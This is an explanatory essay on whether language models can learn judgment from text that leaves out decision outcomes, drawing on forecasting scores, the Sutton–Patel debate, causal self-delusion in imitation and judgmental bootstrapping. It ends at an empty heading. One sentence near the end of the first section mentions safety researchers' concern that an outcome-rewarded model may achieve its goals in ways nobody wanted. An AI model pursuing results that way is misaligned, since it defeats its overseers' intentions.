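# Can Language Models Learn Judgment Without Observing the Consequences of Decisions?

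## Judgment, calibration and the outcomes missing from text

Language models learn most of what they can do from written text, and much of that text concerns decisions. For example, a company's files might include a memo recommending entry into a new market. It covers the likely competitors, the cost of a local warehouse and a sales forecast for the third year, and a director has signed it. Nothing else in the file mentions the new market, so a reader can't tell whether the venture earned back twice its cost or closed after eighteen months. A model trained on the memo can learn how people argue for entering a market and what a director expects to read, but it can't learn from that file whether the argument was any good.

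Judgment is the ability to estimate uncertain things and to choose well when no rule gives the answer. Records like the memo contain plenty of people's reasoning but often leave out what happened after the decision. Whether a model can learn judgment from such records, or only learn to imitate how experts talk, depends partly on how developers train it, because they check its output against quite different things at different stages of training.

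### What each kind of training checks

Pretraining comes first. The model reads a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training then raises the probability of the token that actually came next. In the notation of *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model maximises

$$\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

the summed log probability of each token given the ones before it. Something real does settle each of these predictions, but it is the appearance of a word. Suppose nine market-entry memos in ten predict a profit and four ventures in ten make one. Pretraining on the memos favours a model that expects the next memo to predict a profit with 90% probability. The 40% enters only if somebody wrote it down, in a company history, say, or a bankruptcy report, and then it enters as more text to predict, usually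 with nothing to link it to the original memo.

Imitation means training a model to reproduce what people said or did, without checking whether it worked. Its usual form is supervised fine-tuning, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, describes as showing the model instructions paired with good responses. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an effort to train models on the judgments of investment professionals. The stated reason is that experts struggle to put their most important judgments into written instructions. Models trained on an earlier dataset labelled by non-experts performed poorly, so it matters whom the model copies. Real consequences can still influence the training indirectly if somebody chose the experts for their results.

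In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and training adjusts it toward those that receive more reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's ratings. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, and a second neural network is trained to predict their preferences and uses those predictions to score the model's answers. The raters judge advice without waiting to see whether it works. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) also argues that because the reward applies to a single answer rather than a distribution of answers, a model maximizes its reward by putting all its probability on the best-liked response. Developers usually reduce this effect by adding a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model.

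Even a judge who knows the outcome may not fix the problem. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, took a small language model that predicted quite accurately what would happen when a simulated robot arm pushed a cube past a fragile object. They then trained it further on the choices of a truthful judge, who picked whichever of two possible outcomes was closer to what had happened. Bradley-Terry training, a standard way of fitting a model to pairwise preferences, moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the given situation. An outcome can win these comparisons without being likely, because it only has to be closer than its rival to what happened. A model trained with a different objective, which accounted for the judge's rule, learned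 from the same comparisons with almost no such shift. The study tested one model of 1.5 billion parameters on one task, so it shows that the distortion can happen but gives little indication of how large it would be in a commercial chatbot.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning (RL) computes the reward from what happened. In a close relative, RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether a mathematical answer matches or code passes its tests. Those checks can be run immediately, but a forecast can't be checked until the outcome is known. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) had a model give probabilities for real events and rewarded it according to how the events turned out. They used GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same question.

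### Scoring a probability

A forecaster is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often events happen, so about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance do happen. A single forecast reveals little about calibration. Two scores are commonly used to evaluate many forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

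Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80% chance, and eight of them happen. For those eight, the gap between forecast and outcome is 0.2, which squares to 0.04. For the other two, it is 0.8, which squares to 0.64. The squares add up to 1.6, so the average is 0.16. Two other forecasters consider the same ten events, one giving each a 50% chance and the other 100%.

| Probability given to each event | Brier score | Average log score |
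|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 100% | 0.20 | minus infinity |

The scores disagree about the forecaster who is always certain. On the Brier score, certainty beats a shrug, since it was right eight times. On the log score a single event that the forecaster had declared impossible ruins everything. (Turtel and colleagues, who use the log score as their reward, keep the model's probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999 for this kind of reason.)

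Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. For the Brier score the proof is a line of algebra. If an event happens with frequency $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term on the right is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when $p = q$. The second comes from chance and remains however honest the forecast is. It equals 0.16 when $q$ is 0.8. Someone who could tell in advance which eight events would happen would score 0, so calibration is only part of good judgment. A forecaster who always gives the historical average can be very well calibrated but of little use.

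Seeing outcomes does not by itself produce calibration either. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model on questions about news events whose outcomes were known. They rewarded it only for naming the right answer, so the confidence it stated had no effect on its reward. On their version of the Brier score, its probabilities scored worse than if it had put zero confidence in every answer.

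### Good decisions and lucky ones

An action with an 80% chance of success fails one time in five, and the failure does not make it a mistake. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, concludes that a record of outcomes "measures the wrong thing" if the aim is to grade decisions, unless the decision maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. He also found it impractical to grade choices against expert opinion. His test case, sorting insurance claims, had no answer key, and one built from expert opinion would have depended on which experts he asked. He instead measures how closely a model's choices meet the consistency requirements of expected-utility theory. Luck does not affect this measure, but it does not test whether the model's beliefs about the claims are true.

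*Gather or Act* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of how hindsight changes the way a decision looks. The operator of a chemical plant sees that a group of sensor readings has stopped changing. Either a network link has failed, which takes about 40 minutes to repair, or an electronic module has frozen, which takes about an hour to replace. The operator doesn't know which, and could find out by spending two minutes tracing the link. Anyone who already knows the cause will see those two minutes as wasted.

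In a simulation with 9,908 such decision points, hindsight labels, computed with the true cause known, made gathering evidence the best choice about 1% of the time. Mohammadi Ruzbahani then took decisions where two causes looked alike and weighted each cause by its probability given what the operator had seen, which made gathering evidence the best choice in 15.5% of them. He also proves that if those probabilities are right, and under one further assumption about the noise, the two kinds of label have the same average, though the hindsight labels are noisier. In the simulation, learning from hindsight labels did some harm when the stakes were high and very little in ordinary cases. A single outcome is therefore poor evidence about a decision. Many outcomes can be good evidence when they are matched to what the decision maker could see at the time, but the memo doesn't come with any.

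### Forecasts and decisions

An event does not depend on who forecasts it, so an election result can be used to score any forecast of it, whether 60% or 90%. A decision, however, changes what happens, and we see the result of only the option chosen. If the director had refused to sign, the company would have learned nothing about the sales it gave up. Mohammadi Ruzbahani built a simulator because real incident logs contain only one action per situation.

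Decisions also change what gets recorded. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had models buy produce for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. When a shelf is empty, the sales log doesn't record the shoppers who would have bought something. A restaurant that receives less than it ordered cuts its orders weeks later. A buyer who treats the log as a complete record of demand will conclude that demand is weak and order even less.

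The same experiment gives a reason not to treat forecasting skill as decision skill. In 136 cases a model wrote down a numerical forecast of demand, and in 107 of them it then stocked less than 60% of that amount. Some caution about perishable goods is sensible, but the models that bought less also earned less. Evidence that a model forecasts well therefore supports only part of the claim that it has judgment.

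### How often is the outcome really missing?

Nobody appears to have measured how often text leaves out the outcomes of decisions, though it seems obvious that it does. No published figure gives the share of decisions in a training corpus whose results appear in the same document or elsewhere in the corpus.

The closest evidence is a by-product of work by Chandak and colleagues. They had one model write three forecasting questions from each of 248,321 news articles, and had another check, among other things, whether the article settled the answer. About 60% of articles yielded at least one valid question, which suggests that news reports many outcomes. But this figure covers events of any kind, such as who became prime minister, and doesn't measure how often news follows up on decisions. Some of the remaining articles must also have failed because the model wrote bad questions.

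News coverage appears to include much less follow-up. In *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*, Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues (2017) examined coverage of studies linking risk factors to diseases. Newspapers ran 234 articles on 35 initial findings that later research failed to confirm, but only four articles reporting a refutation. Crime reporting may have a similar gap. Dailey and Wenger (2016) write in *Source Variety, Event Frequency, and Context in Newspaper Crime Reporting* that newspapers report an arrest but often ignore the proceedings that follow, though they base this on earlier literature, not their own count.

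Research papers are better in this respect because they normally report both what the researchers tried and what they found. Selection happens afterwards, when newspapers choose which studies to cover. In data from Dumas-Mallet and colleagues, 43% of initial studies found no effect, and newspapers covered none of those. Someone who read only the newspapers would have seen many outcomes but misjudged how often studies find an effect, which is arguably worse than seeing no outcomes.

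Court files can mislead in the same way. Many lawsuits end in a private settlement that appears in the court record only as a voluntary dismissal. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) therefore counts such cases as losses for the plaintiff, although some of those plaintiffs were presumably paid.

The best figures on large, slow decisions come from the British government. The Evaluation Task Force's *Government Major Projects Evaluation Review* (2025) examined 227 projects with a total cost of £834 billion and found that 34% had good plans for evaluating their results. The share was 68% for construction and infrastructure projects and 2% for military ones. Because these are only plans, the share of projects with published results must be lower for now. The position is improving, since major projects must now publish their business cases and log their evaluations in a public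 registry, according to the Evaluation Task Force's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026). Even then, the case for a railway and its evaluation will be separate documents, written years apart. Private companies face no such duty, and many skip the post-audit, which checks a finished investment against the forecasts that justified it.

Some professional records include the outcomes of the decisions they describe. Lightning Rod, the company where Turtel and colleagues work, turned a few hundred admissions from a public database of hospital records into about 7,000 prediction examples, drawing questions from the earlier part of each record and answers from the later part. Hospital staff keep writing about the same patient in the same file, so the outcome is recorded alongside the decision within days. The premise that outcomes are missing from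 text is weakest for records like these and strongest for something like the market-entry memo, which is private, slow to resolve and no longer of interest to the person who filed it.

People who accept some version of the premise still disagree about what to do. Some, most forcefully the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton, argue that a model must learn from the consequences of its own actions, because imitation alone gives it no feedback on whether it was right. Others think copying experts can be enough, since experts' writing already reflects what they learned from outcomes they experienced. Those who train models on resolved forecasts think developers can supply the missing outcomes afterwards. Some safety researchers would reward a model for plans that an overseer judges wise in advance, and never for results, because a model that learns to pursue results may achieve them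 in ways nobody wanted.

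## The view that models must see consequences

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*), the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, explained his objections to learning from text. He said that a model of the world would let a system predict what will happen, whereas language models can only "predict what a person would say". Their training data describe situations and what people did in them, with the implied lesson that the model should do the same.

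Sutton argues that a language model has no goal, so nothing it could say is better than anything else. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, and the learner can test its beliefs about which action that is by acting. He argues that without such a ground truth, what a model learns from text isn't even prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is an initial guess about some truth. He adds that events never surprise the model. Patel objected that a model can sensibly predict what a user will say next if asked. Sutton agreed that it would answer well, but said that the model would not change if the user then did something else.

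That is accurate for a released model whose parameters stay fixed while people use it, but less convincing for pretraining. When a news story reports that a bill failed, "failed" is a token to predict. If the model predicted "passed", training corrects its prediction about a real event.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make a similar complaint about training on human ratings. An expert who reads a cake recipe and approves of it gives what they call a prejudgement, while someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted gives a grounded reward, one that reflects the consequences. They accept the second kind of human feedback but worry that a model trained on prejudgements can never discover a strategy that its raters underrate. They suggest that a model trained on the thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits.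 People got past such ideas by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton argue that without that contact with the world a model becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

Their leading example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. This is good evidence that feedback can take a system well beyond its human examples. But Sutton told Patel that mathematics is different because it resembles computation, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. We can therefore infer little from AI's success in mathematics about whether a model can acquire business or medical judgment.

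Sutton has since started a company to pursue the idea. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left Keen, John Carmack's AI firm, in July 2026. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with Sutton and his co-founder from the same year, he relies on what he calls the big world hypothesis. He argues that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so no training set can prepare an agent for the particular situations it will face. He also calls training on synthetic data "a big mistake" because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. He estimates that fluent language makes up 20 to 25% of intelligence.

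He sounds milder about prior knowledge than he did in 2025, saying that it and learning "should be friends". Javed objects only to learning stopping after pretraining, however much pretraining there is. That is quite close to what Patel had proposed.

Sutton wants this continued learning to produce more than a grasp of physics. *Turing Award Winner Richard Sutton* (Hu, 2026), a report in Chinese, describes a July talk in which Sutton said a world model should answer questions like "If I take this job, will I be happy?", which is a question of judgment. He conceded that nobody can yet build OaK, his proposed design, so no experiment has shown that a system of this kind acquires such judgment.

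### Patel's reply

In a follow-up, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel (2025) argued that imitation and RL differ only in degree. In his view, imitation is "just short horizon RL" with an episode one token long. The model guesses the next token and receives a reward based on how well it predicted.

The mathematics supports him up to a point. Suppose a model assigns probability $P$ to the token that in fact comes next. It draws a guess at random from its probabilities and earns 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its expected reward is then $P$, and RL adjusts the parameters in the direction

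$$\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P,$$

while pretraining follows $\nabla \log P$. For a single prediction these point the same way and differ only in the size of the step. The reward still depends on which word an author wrote, however, and not on whether the author was right.

Patel grants this, but he thinks the more useful question is whether imitation helps a model learn from ground truth later. As evidence that it does, he cites the models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers trained these models by RL on problems with checkable answers, but they started with pretrained models, and Patel says nobody knows how to get the same result from scratch.

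He also points out that a model rewarded only for the final result learns about one bit per episode, though an episode may run to tens of thousands of tokens. In the interview, he had asked about a startup that pays off, if at all, after ten years. Sutton replied that a learner can keep a running estimate of its eventual success and treat any rise in the estimate as an immediate reward, as a chess player learns from taking a piece long before the game ends. This method, temporal-difference learning, is one of those Sutton is known for. It lets a learner improve from progress within a venture, but the learner needs finished ventures to correct its estimates, and a founder may see only two or three in a career.

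A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* thought the two talked past each other because Patel had science and engineering in mind, while Sutton's model of intelligence was a human infant. For judgment, their dispute can be narrowed to whether text that omits outcomes contains the information a model needs, whatever algorithm is used to train it.

### Two worlds with the same notes

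In a hypothetical World A, 60% of patients recover with a drug and 40% recover without it. In a hypothetical World B, the figures are reversed. Doctors in both worlds give the drug to 70% of their patients, write the same notes explaining why, and never record the outcomes. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that sicker patients are no more or less likely to get the drug.

| | World A | World B |
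|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 60% | 40% |
| Recovery without it | 40% | 60% |
| Patients treated | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery under the doctors' practice | 54% | 46% |
| Recovery if every patient gets the better option | 60% | 60% |

The notes are the same in both worlds, so training only on the notes produces the same model in both. It can learn to write a flawless justification for prescribing, but it will recommend the drug equally often where the drug helps and where it harms. Statisticians would say the drug's effect is not identified, meaning that different effects would produce the same data. More notes or a larger model would not change that.

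We can also calculate how much the missing information would improve recovery. If a model recommends the drug to a share $t$ of patients, the recovery rate is $0.4 + 0.2t$ in World A and $0.6 - 0.2t$ in World B. The average of the two is 50% for every value of $t$, so no prescribing policy learned from the notes can do better than that across the two worlds. Someone who knew which world they were in would achieve 60%.

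Forecasts have the same limit. The model's best single forecast of a treated patient's chance of recovery across both worlds is 50%, which is ten percentage points off in each. This forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25, while a forecaster who knows the true rate gets 0.24. The scores differ by only 0.01, but choosing the wrong treatment for everybody means 20 fewer recoveries per hundred patients. A small difference in forecasting scores can therefore accompany a large difference in the quality of decisions.

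The argument is valid, but it assumes that nothing in the text depends on which world produced it. One way for this to fail is that somebody records outcomes. Suppose a hospital follows up 100 treated patients and publishes the number who recovered. More than half will have recovered with a probability of about 97% in World A and under 2% in World B. One modest study among millions of notes is then enough to tell the worlds apart, if the model connects the study with the notes and the hospital would have published either result. (If doctors prefer to treat the sickest patients, even complete records can mislead about what the drug does.)

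The other way is that the doctors learned from outcomes, even if they never wrote them down. Doctors in World B who watched their patients might cut back to treating only 30%. The notes would then differ between the worlds, and a model that copied the usual choice would recommend the drug only where it works.

Patel gave Sutton an example of this from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Nobody can work out from first principles how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so young hunters copy their elders, whose methods reflect what happened to many earlier generations. Sutton agreed with the account but called such imitation "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". Even so, copying a good method works for the hunter. The important question for a model is how often the people who wrote its training text had learned from consequences in this way.

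### When do experts learn from outcomes?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman documented errors of judgment, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, studied firefighters and other professionals who make good decisions quickly. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, looked for where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that expert intuition deserves trust when the environment contains regular cues to what will happen and the expert has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues.

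Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before the blood test shows it. They see many babies, the signs are real, and they find out within days whether they were right. Professionals who pick individual stocks or forecast politics years ahead don't meet the first condition, so decades of experience doesn't necessarily make them better.

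Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. This matters for a model that learns from what experts write, because a nurse's note and a stock tip can sound equally sure. By imitating them, the model learns the confidence of both but only the nurse's skill, and it would need other evidence to distinguish the skilled source from the unskilled one.

Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. In *Educating Intuition*, Robin Hogarth (2001) called a learning environment kind if its feedback is accurate and complete, and wicked if the feedback is missing or distorted. One of his examples is a physician in early twentieth-century New York who had a reputation for spotting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. His predictions were often right because he felt patients' tongues without washing his hands between examinations, and so infected them.

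The physician's case notes would have included outcomes, and his forecasts might have been well calibrated, but a model that copied his examinations would have spread the disease. Sutton's remedy might not have helped much either, because the physician did act and see what followed. He drew the wrong lesson because he never tried skipping the examination.

The best-known evidence on experts with slow and ambiguous feedback comes from Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock collected about 82,000 probability forecasts over roughly two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, forecast more accurately than these experts. Specialists did little better than well-informed people from outside the field. When a forecast failed, experts often said that they had been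 nearly right, or right but too early, so seeing the outcome didn't necessarily teach them much.

Tetlock also found that the experts most in demand with the media tended to be less accurate. He was not studying training data, but his finding suggests that such data overrepresents less accurate experts, since the people journalists quote most also contribute more of the text. Combining many experts' judgments can cancel their random errors, but not the mistakes they share.

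It is therefore reasonable to hope that experts' writing already contains the lessons of experience in neonatal nursing, but much less reasonable in political forecasting. The market-entry memo seems closer to political forecasting, because its author may propose only a few such ventures in a career, waits years for each result, and can blame a failure on the exchange rate.

### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

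Imitation can fail even when the experts are excellent and the text records every outcome. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simple game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. Somebody tells an expert where the prize is, and she opens that box. The record of many such games lists the box she opened and what was inside, but not what she knew beforehand.

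A model trained on this record learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. Both predictions are correct for her. If she opens box 1, the model is right to infer that the prize is there, since she would otherwise have opened box 2.

Then the model takes her place. Nobody tells it where the prize is, so it follows her frequencies and picks a box at random, say box 1. It now predicts what it will find, using the same record:

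$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{box 1}) = 1.$$

The model assigns a 100% probability to winning, and it would have done the same if it had picked box 2. It wins half the time, so its Brier score is 0.5, twice as bad as always predicting 50%.

The model has treated its own choice as if it were the expert's. Her choice depended on where the prize was, so it carried information about that. The model's choice depended on chance and carries none. The location is a confounder, a hidden factor that affected both what the expert did and what she found. A correct calculation leaves the location at 50–50 and asks what opening box 1 would lead to in each case:

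$$P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{box 1})) = \tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = \tfrac12.$$

The word "do" marks an action the model took itself rather than one it observed someone else take. Ortega and colleagues call the false certainty a self-delusion.

When the expert is less reliable, a few bad outcomes may not correct the model. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator that doesn't know the best machine starts by playing machine 3 and loses. If it treats its own choice as the expert's, the choice multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any one of the others, by six (0.6 against 0.1). The loss divides those odds by three (0.25 against 0.75). Together they double the odds, so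 the imitator is more convinced that machine 3 is the best after losing than it was before playing.

In one simulated run, the imitator played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. It never tried machine 1, which was the best. Imitators that treated their past choices as their own actions explored more and found the best machine.

A language model is in a similar position whenever it continues text it has just written. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can't identify a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of the text the model must continue. People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model carries on as though Maxwell were the author. Something like this could happen with the memo. Suppose directors often recommend a market after a private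 call with somebody who works there, but never mention the call. A model that happens to write "we should enter" may then forecast sales as if it had made such a call.

The problem disappears if the model can see everything the expert knew. In the prize example, imitation works perfectly if the record shown to the model includes the prize's location. Ortega and colleagues add that the effect can be negligible when the rest of the text contains enough information about what the expert knew. A memo that includes the phone call is therefore safer to learn from than one that omits it.

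When the information stays hidden, one remedy is to let the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden fact says what she would have done at each step. This requires an available expert but no reward based on outcomes, so it only partly supports Sutton's view. It also doesn't work with an archive, because once the model makes a choice that differs from the recorded one, the archive doesn't contain what would have followed. Ortega and colleagues left learning from archives alone as an open problem.

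Douglas and colleagues argue that retraining a model on its own actions and their results will help, but that a larger model or more of the same data won't. They also found a related failure that involves no hidden facts about the world. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. The model learns from players who choose at random and then imitates the winners.

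Only a third of those winners began with a diamond, because most players who did so made mistakes later. The model therefore begins with a diamond only a third of the time and wins two games in three, even though a diamond is the better opening for a model that plays the remaining rounds perfectly. If it then learns repeatedly from its own winning games, the share of games that begin with a diamond rises to a half, then two-thirds, then four-fifths, and approaches 100%.

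Douglas and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to the best possible play in simplified decision problems of this kind, and confirmed the improvement with small models playing simple games. They suggest that RLHF may help chatbots partly because it too trains them on their own answers, but they did not test this on language models. RLHF supplies only a rater's opinion of each answer, whereas the card player's training uses the result of the game. Retraining a model on market entry in the same way would require somebody to act on its recommendations and wait years for the results.

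## The view that copying experts can be enough

Long before language models existed, psychologists asked whether a copy of an expert could judge better than the expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, described a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who uses telephone interviews to estimate how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. The centre only occasionally learns what happened to a caller, so it has no reliable outcomes for correcting the estimates. Goldberg supposed that the estimates correlate at about 0.40 with callers' later behaviour (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). He asked whether anyone could raise that correlation without collecting outcomes.

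He thought so because people are inconsistent. A clinician who is bored, tired or ill may rate a case differently than they rated an identical one the week before. The difference has nothing to do with the caller, so removing it should make the estimates more accurate.

The technique for removing it is now called judgmental bootstrapping. An expert rates a set of cases, each described by the same numerical cues, such as the number of past suicide attempts. An analyst then fits a linear regression to the ratings:

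$$\hat{Y} = a + b_1X_1 + b_2X_2 + \dots + b_KX_K.$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the regression's prediction of the expert's rating, the $X$s are the cues, and the $b$s are the weights the expert appears to give them. The regression then rates new cases in the expert's place, and it always gives identical cases the same rating. This is a very simple form of imitation, and it doesn't use outcomes.

The copy could also be worse than the expert. An expert may know that one cue matters only in combination with another, and a weighted sum can't represent that. Copying therefore helps only if removing the expert's random errors improves accuracy more than losing this kind of insight reduces it.

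Goldberg tested this with data that another psychologist, Paul Meehl, had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as either psychotic or neurotic, which gave Goldberg known answers to check against. A diagnosis is itself a clinician's judgment, so it is a weaker check than an event such as a suicide. Clinicians traditionally believed that these scores had to be read as a whole pattern, so the task should have favoured the psychologists over a weighted sum.

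### The lens-model equation

Goldberg compared each psychologist with the copy by means of the lens-model equation, which splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

| Term | Meaning | Typical judge |
|---|---|---|
| $r_a$ | Accuracy: correlation between the judge's ratings and the truth | 0.28 |
| $R_e$ | Correlation between the truth and the best possible weighted sum of the cues | 0.46 |
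| $R_s$ | Correlation between the judge's ratings and the regression that copies them | 0.77 |
| $G$ | Correlation between that copy and the best possible weighted sum | 0.68 |
| $C$ | Correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained, in the truth and in the ratings | 0.08 |

The first part of the equation gives 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or about 0.24. The second part, which covers whatever the judge gets right that a weighted sum can't express, adds 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.05. The total is 0.29. The actual average was 0.28, and the two differ because the inputs are rounded averages over 29 people.

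A regression agrees perfectly with itself, so for the copy $R_s$ is 1 and the second part disappears. Its accuracy is simply

$$G\,R_e = 0.68 \times 0.46 \approx 0.31.$$

Consistency raised the copy's accuracy by about 0.07, while losing the psychologist's subtler insights lowered it by about 0.05, leaving a small net gain. Of the 29 copies, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they came from. When Goldberg built the copies from only 86 patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

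In the equation, this kind of copying raises $R_s$ to 1 but doesn't change $G$, because $G$ depends on whether the judge gives each cue the right weight. An analyst who never sees a diagnosis can't tell when a weight is wrong.

### What outcomes added

Goldberg's full ranking shows how far copying went in this task and how much further outcomes could take it.

| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnosis |
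|---|---|
| Best weighted sum of the 11 scores, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |
| Simple formula derived with the help of diagnoses | 0.44 |
| Most accurate copy | 0.43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Copy of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical copy | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Least accurate copy | 0.16 |
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |

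Averaging the whole panel's judgments worked better than copying a typical member with a regression. Copying the average with a regression worked slightly worse than using the average itself. Averaging had already cancelled much of the members' inconsistency, so the regression had less noise to remove, but it still lost some of their insight.

The simple formula adds three of the scores and subtracts two others. It beat the panel by 0.09, which is a fair measure of what outcomes added here and is more than the 0.07 gained by consulting 29 psychologists instead of one. The panel's $G$ helps explain the formula's lead. If each psychologist had misjudged the weights in a different way, averaging would have cancelled the mistakes and brought $G$ close to 1. It rose only from 0.68 to 0.72, so the psychologists must have shared most of their misjudgment.

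One copy, however, reached 0.43 without using any diagnoses, which was almost as good as the formula. It was a copy of the psychologist who ranked third in accuracy. This psychologist evidently used weights that were close to right but applied them inconsistently. An organisation that had copied this person would have gained little from also using outcomes.

It is hard to know which expert to copy. Goldberg looked for a way to identify the best judge without using the diagnoses and didn't find one. Consistent psychologists were no more accurate than inconsistent ones. Copies of psychologists who agreed with the panel did about as well as the panel, while copies of those who disagreed with it did either much better or much worse. To find out which, someone has to check at least a few answers against the diagnoses.

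### Results in other tasks

Copies of human judges outperform the judges themselves on many tasks, though usually by a modest margin. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks and 1,110 copies, excluding studies in which the judges received feedback. On average, the copy's correlation with the truth was 0.07 higher than the judge's, and copies did better in 42 of the 52 tasks.

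The evidence is less clear for experts, who matter most here. Their copies gained only 0.03 on average, with a confidence interval that includes zero, while copies of novices gained 0.12. After correcting for measurement error and similar problems in a subset of the studies, Kaufmann and Wittmann estimated an average gain of 0.23 and found that experts benefited more than novices. So the estimated gain for experts depends heavily on the statistical method. The gain also varies by task. Copying did not improve forecasts of temperature and rainfall, perhaps because those forecasters were already consistent, and five students who guessed people's IQs from inkblot tests beat their copies by 0.19.

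Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, reports that the copy forecast better than unaided experts in eight of eleven comparisons, worse in one and equally well in two. He nevertheless recommends the technique only where data on outcomes are missing or poor, and would otherwise fit the regression to outcomes. He also reports that in data from four studies, including Goldberg's, giving every cue equal weight worked better than copying the judges' weights. It seems that the judges' most useful knowledge was which cues to look at and whether each should raise or lower the forecast. A model could plausibly learn this much by imitating what experts write, even if the experts misjudge how much each cue matters.

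Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, varied how much people knew about the task. They asked 1,440 Americans to estimate the average high temperature in each month for three cities and gave them no feedback. One city was in the United States (the "kind" setting), one was elsewhere in the northern hemisphere ("challenging"), and one was in the southern hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed ("wicked"). Half the participants could consult the temperature curve of a large American city of their choice. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's twelve estimates and used it in their place.

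| City | Average error, unaided | Average error with an American city's curve | Total reduction from consulting that curve and then smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.5°F | 9.7°F | 4.7°F |
| Elsewhere in the northern hemisphere | 15.9°F | 12.5°F | 4.1°F |
| Southern hemisphere | 17.9°F | 15.9°F | 3.3°F |

Smoothing reduced the error by 0.75°F for people working unaided and by 0.63°F for those with the American curve. It had no clear effect for American cities and helped most in the southern hemisphere, presumably because people's guesses were more erratic there. Even with both smoothing and the American curve, the error for southern cities was still about 14.6°F. Smoothing can correct an April estimate that is out of line with March and May, but if someone thinks Sydney's summer falls in July, the smoothed curve will still peak in July. The best-informed tenth of participants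 adjusted the American curve well for southern cities, unlike the group as a whole.

These participants weren't experts, and the experiment covered only temperatures. But it shows that copying people can help most on the task they know least about, even though it leaves most of their error uncorrected.

### Copying many people at once

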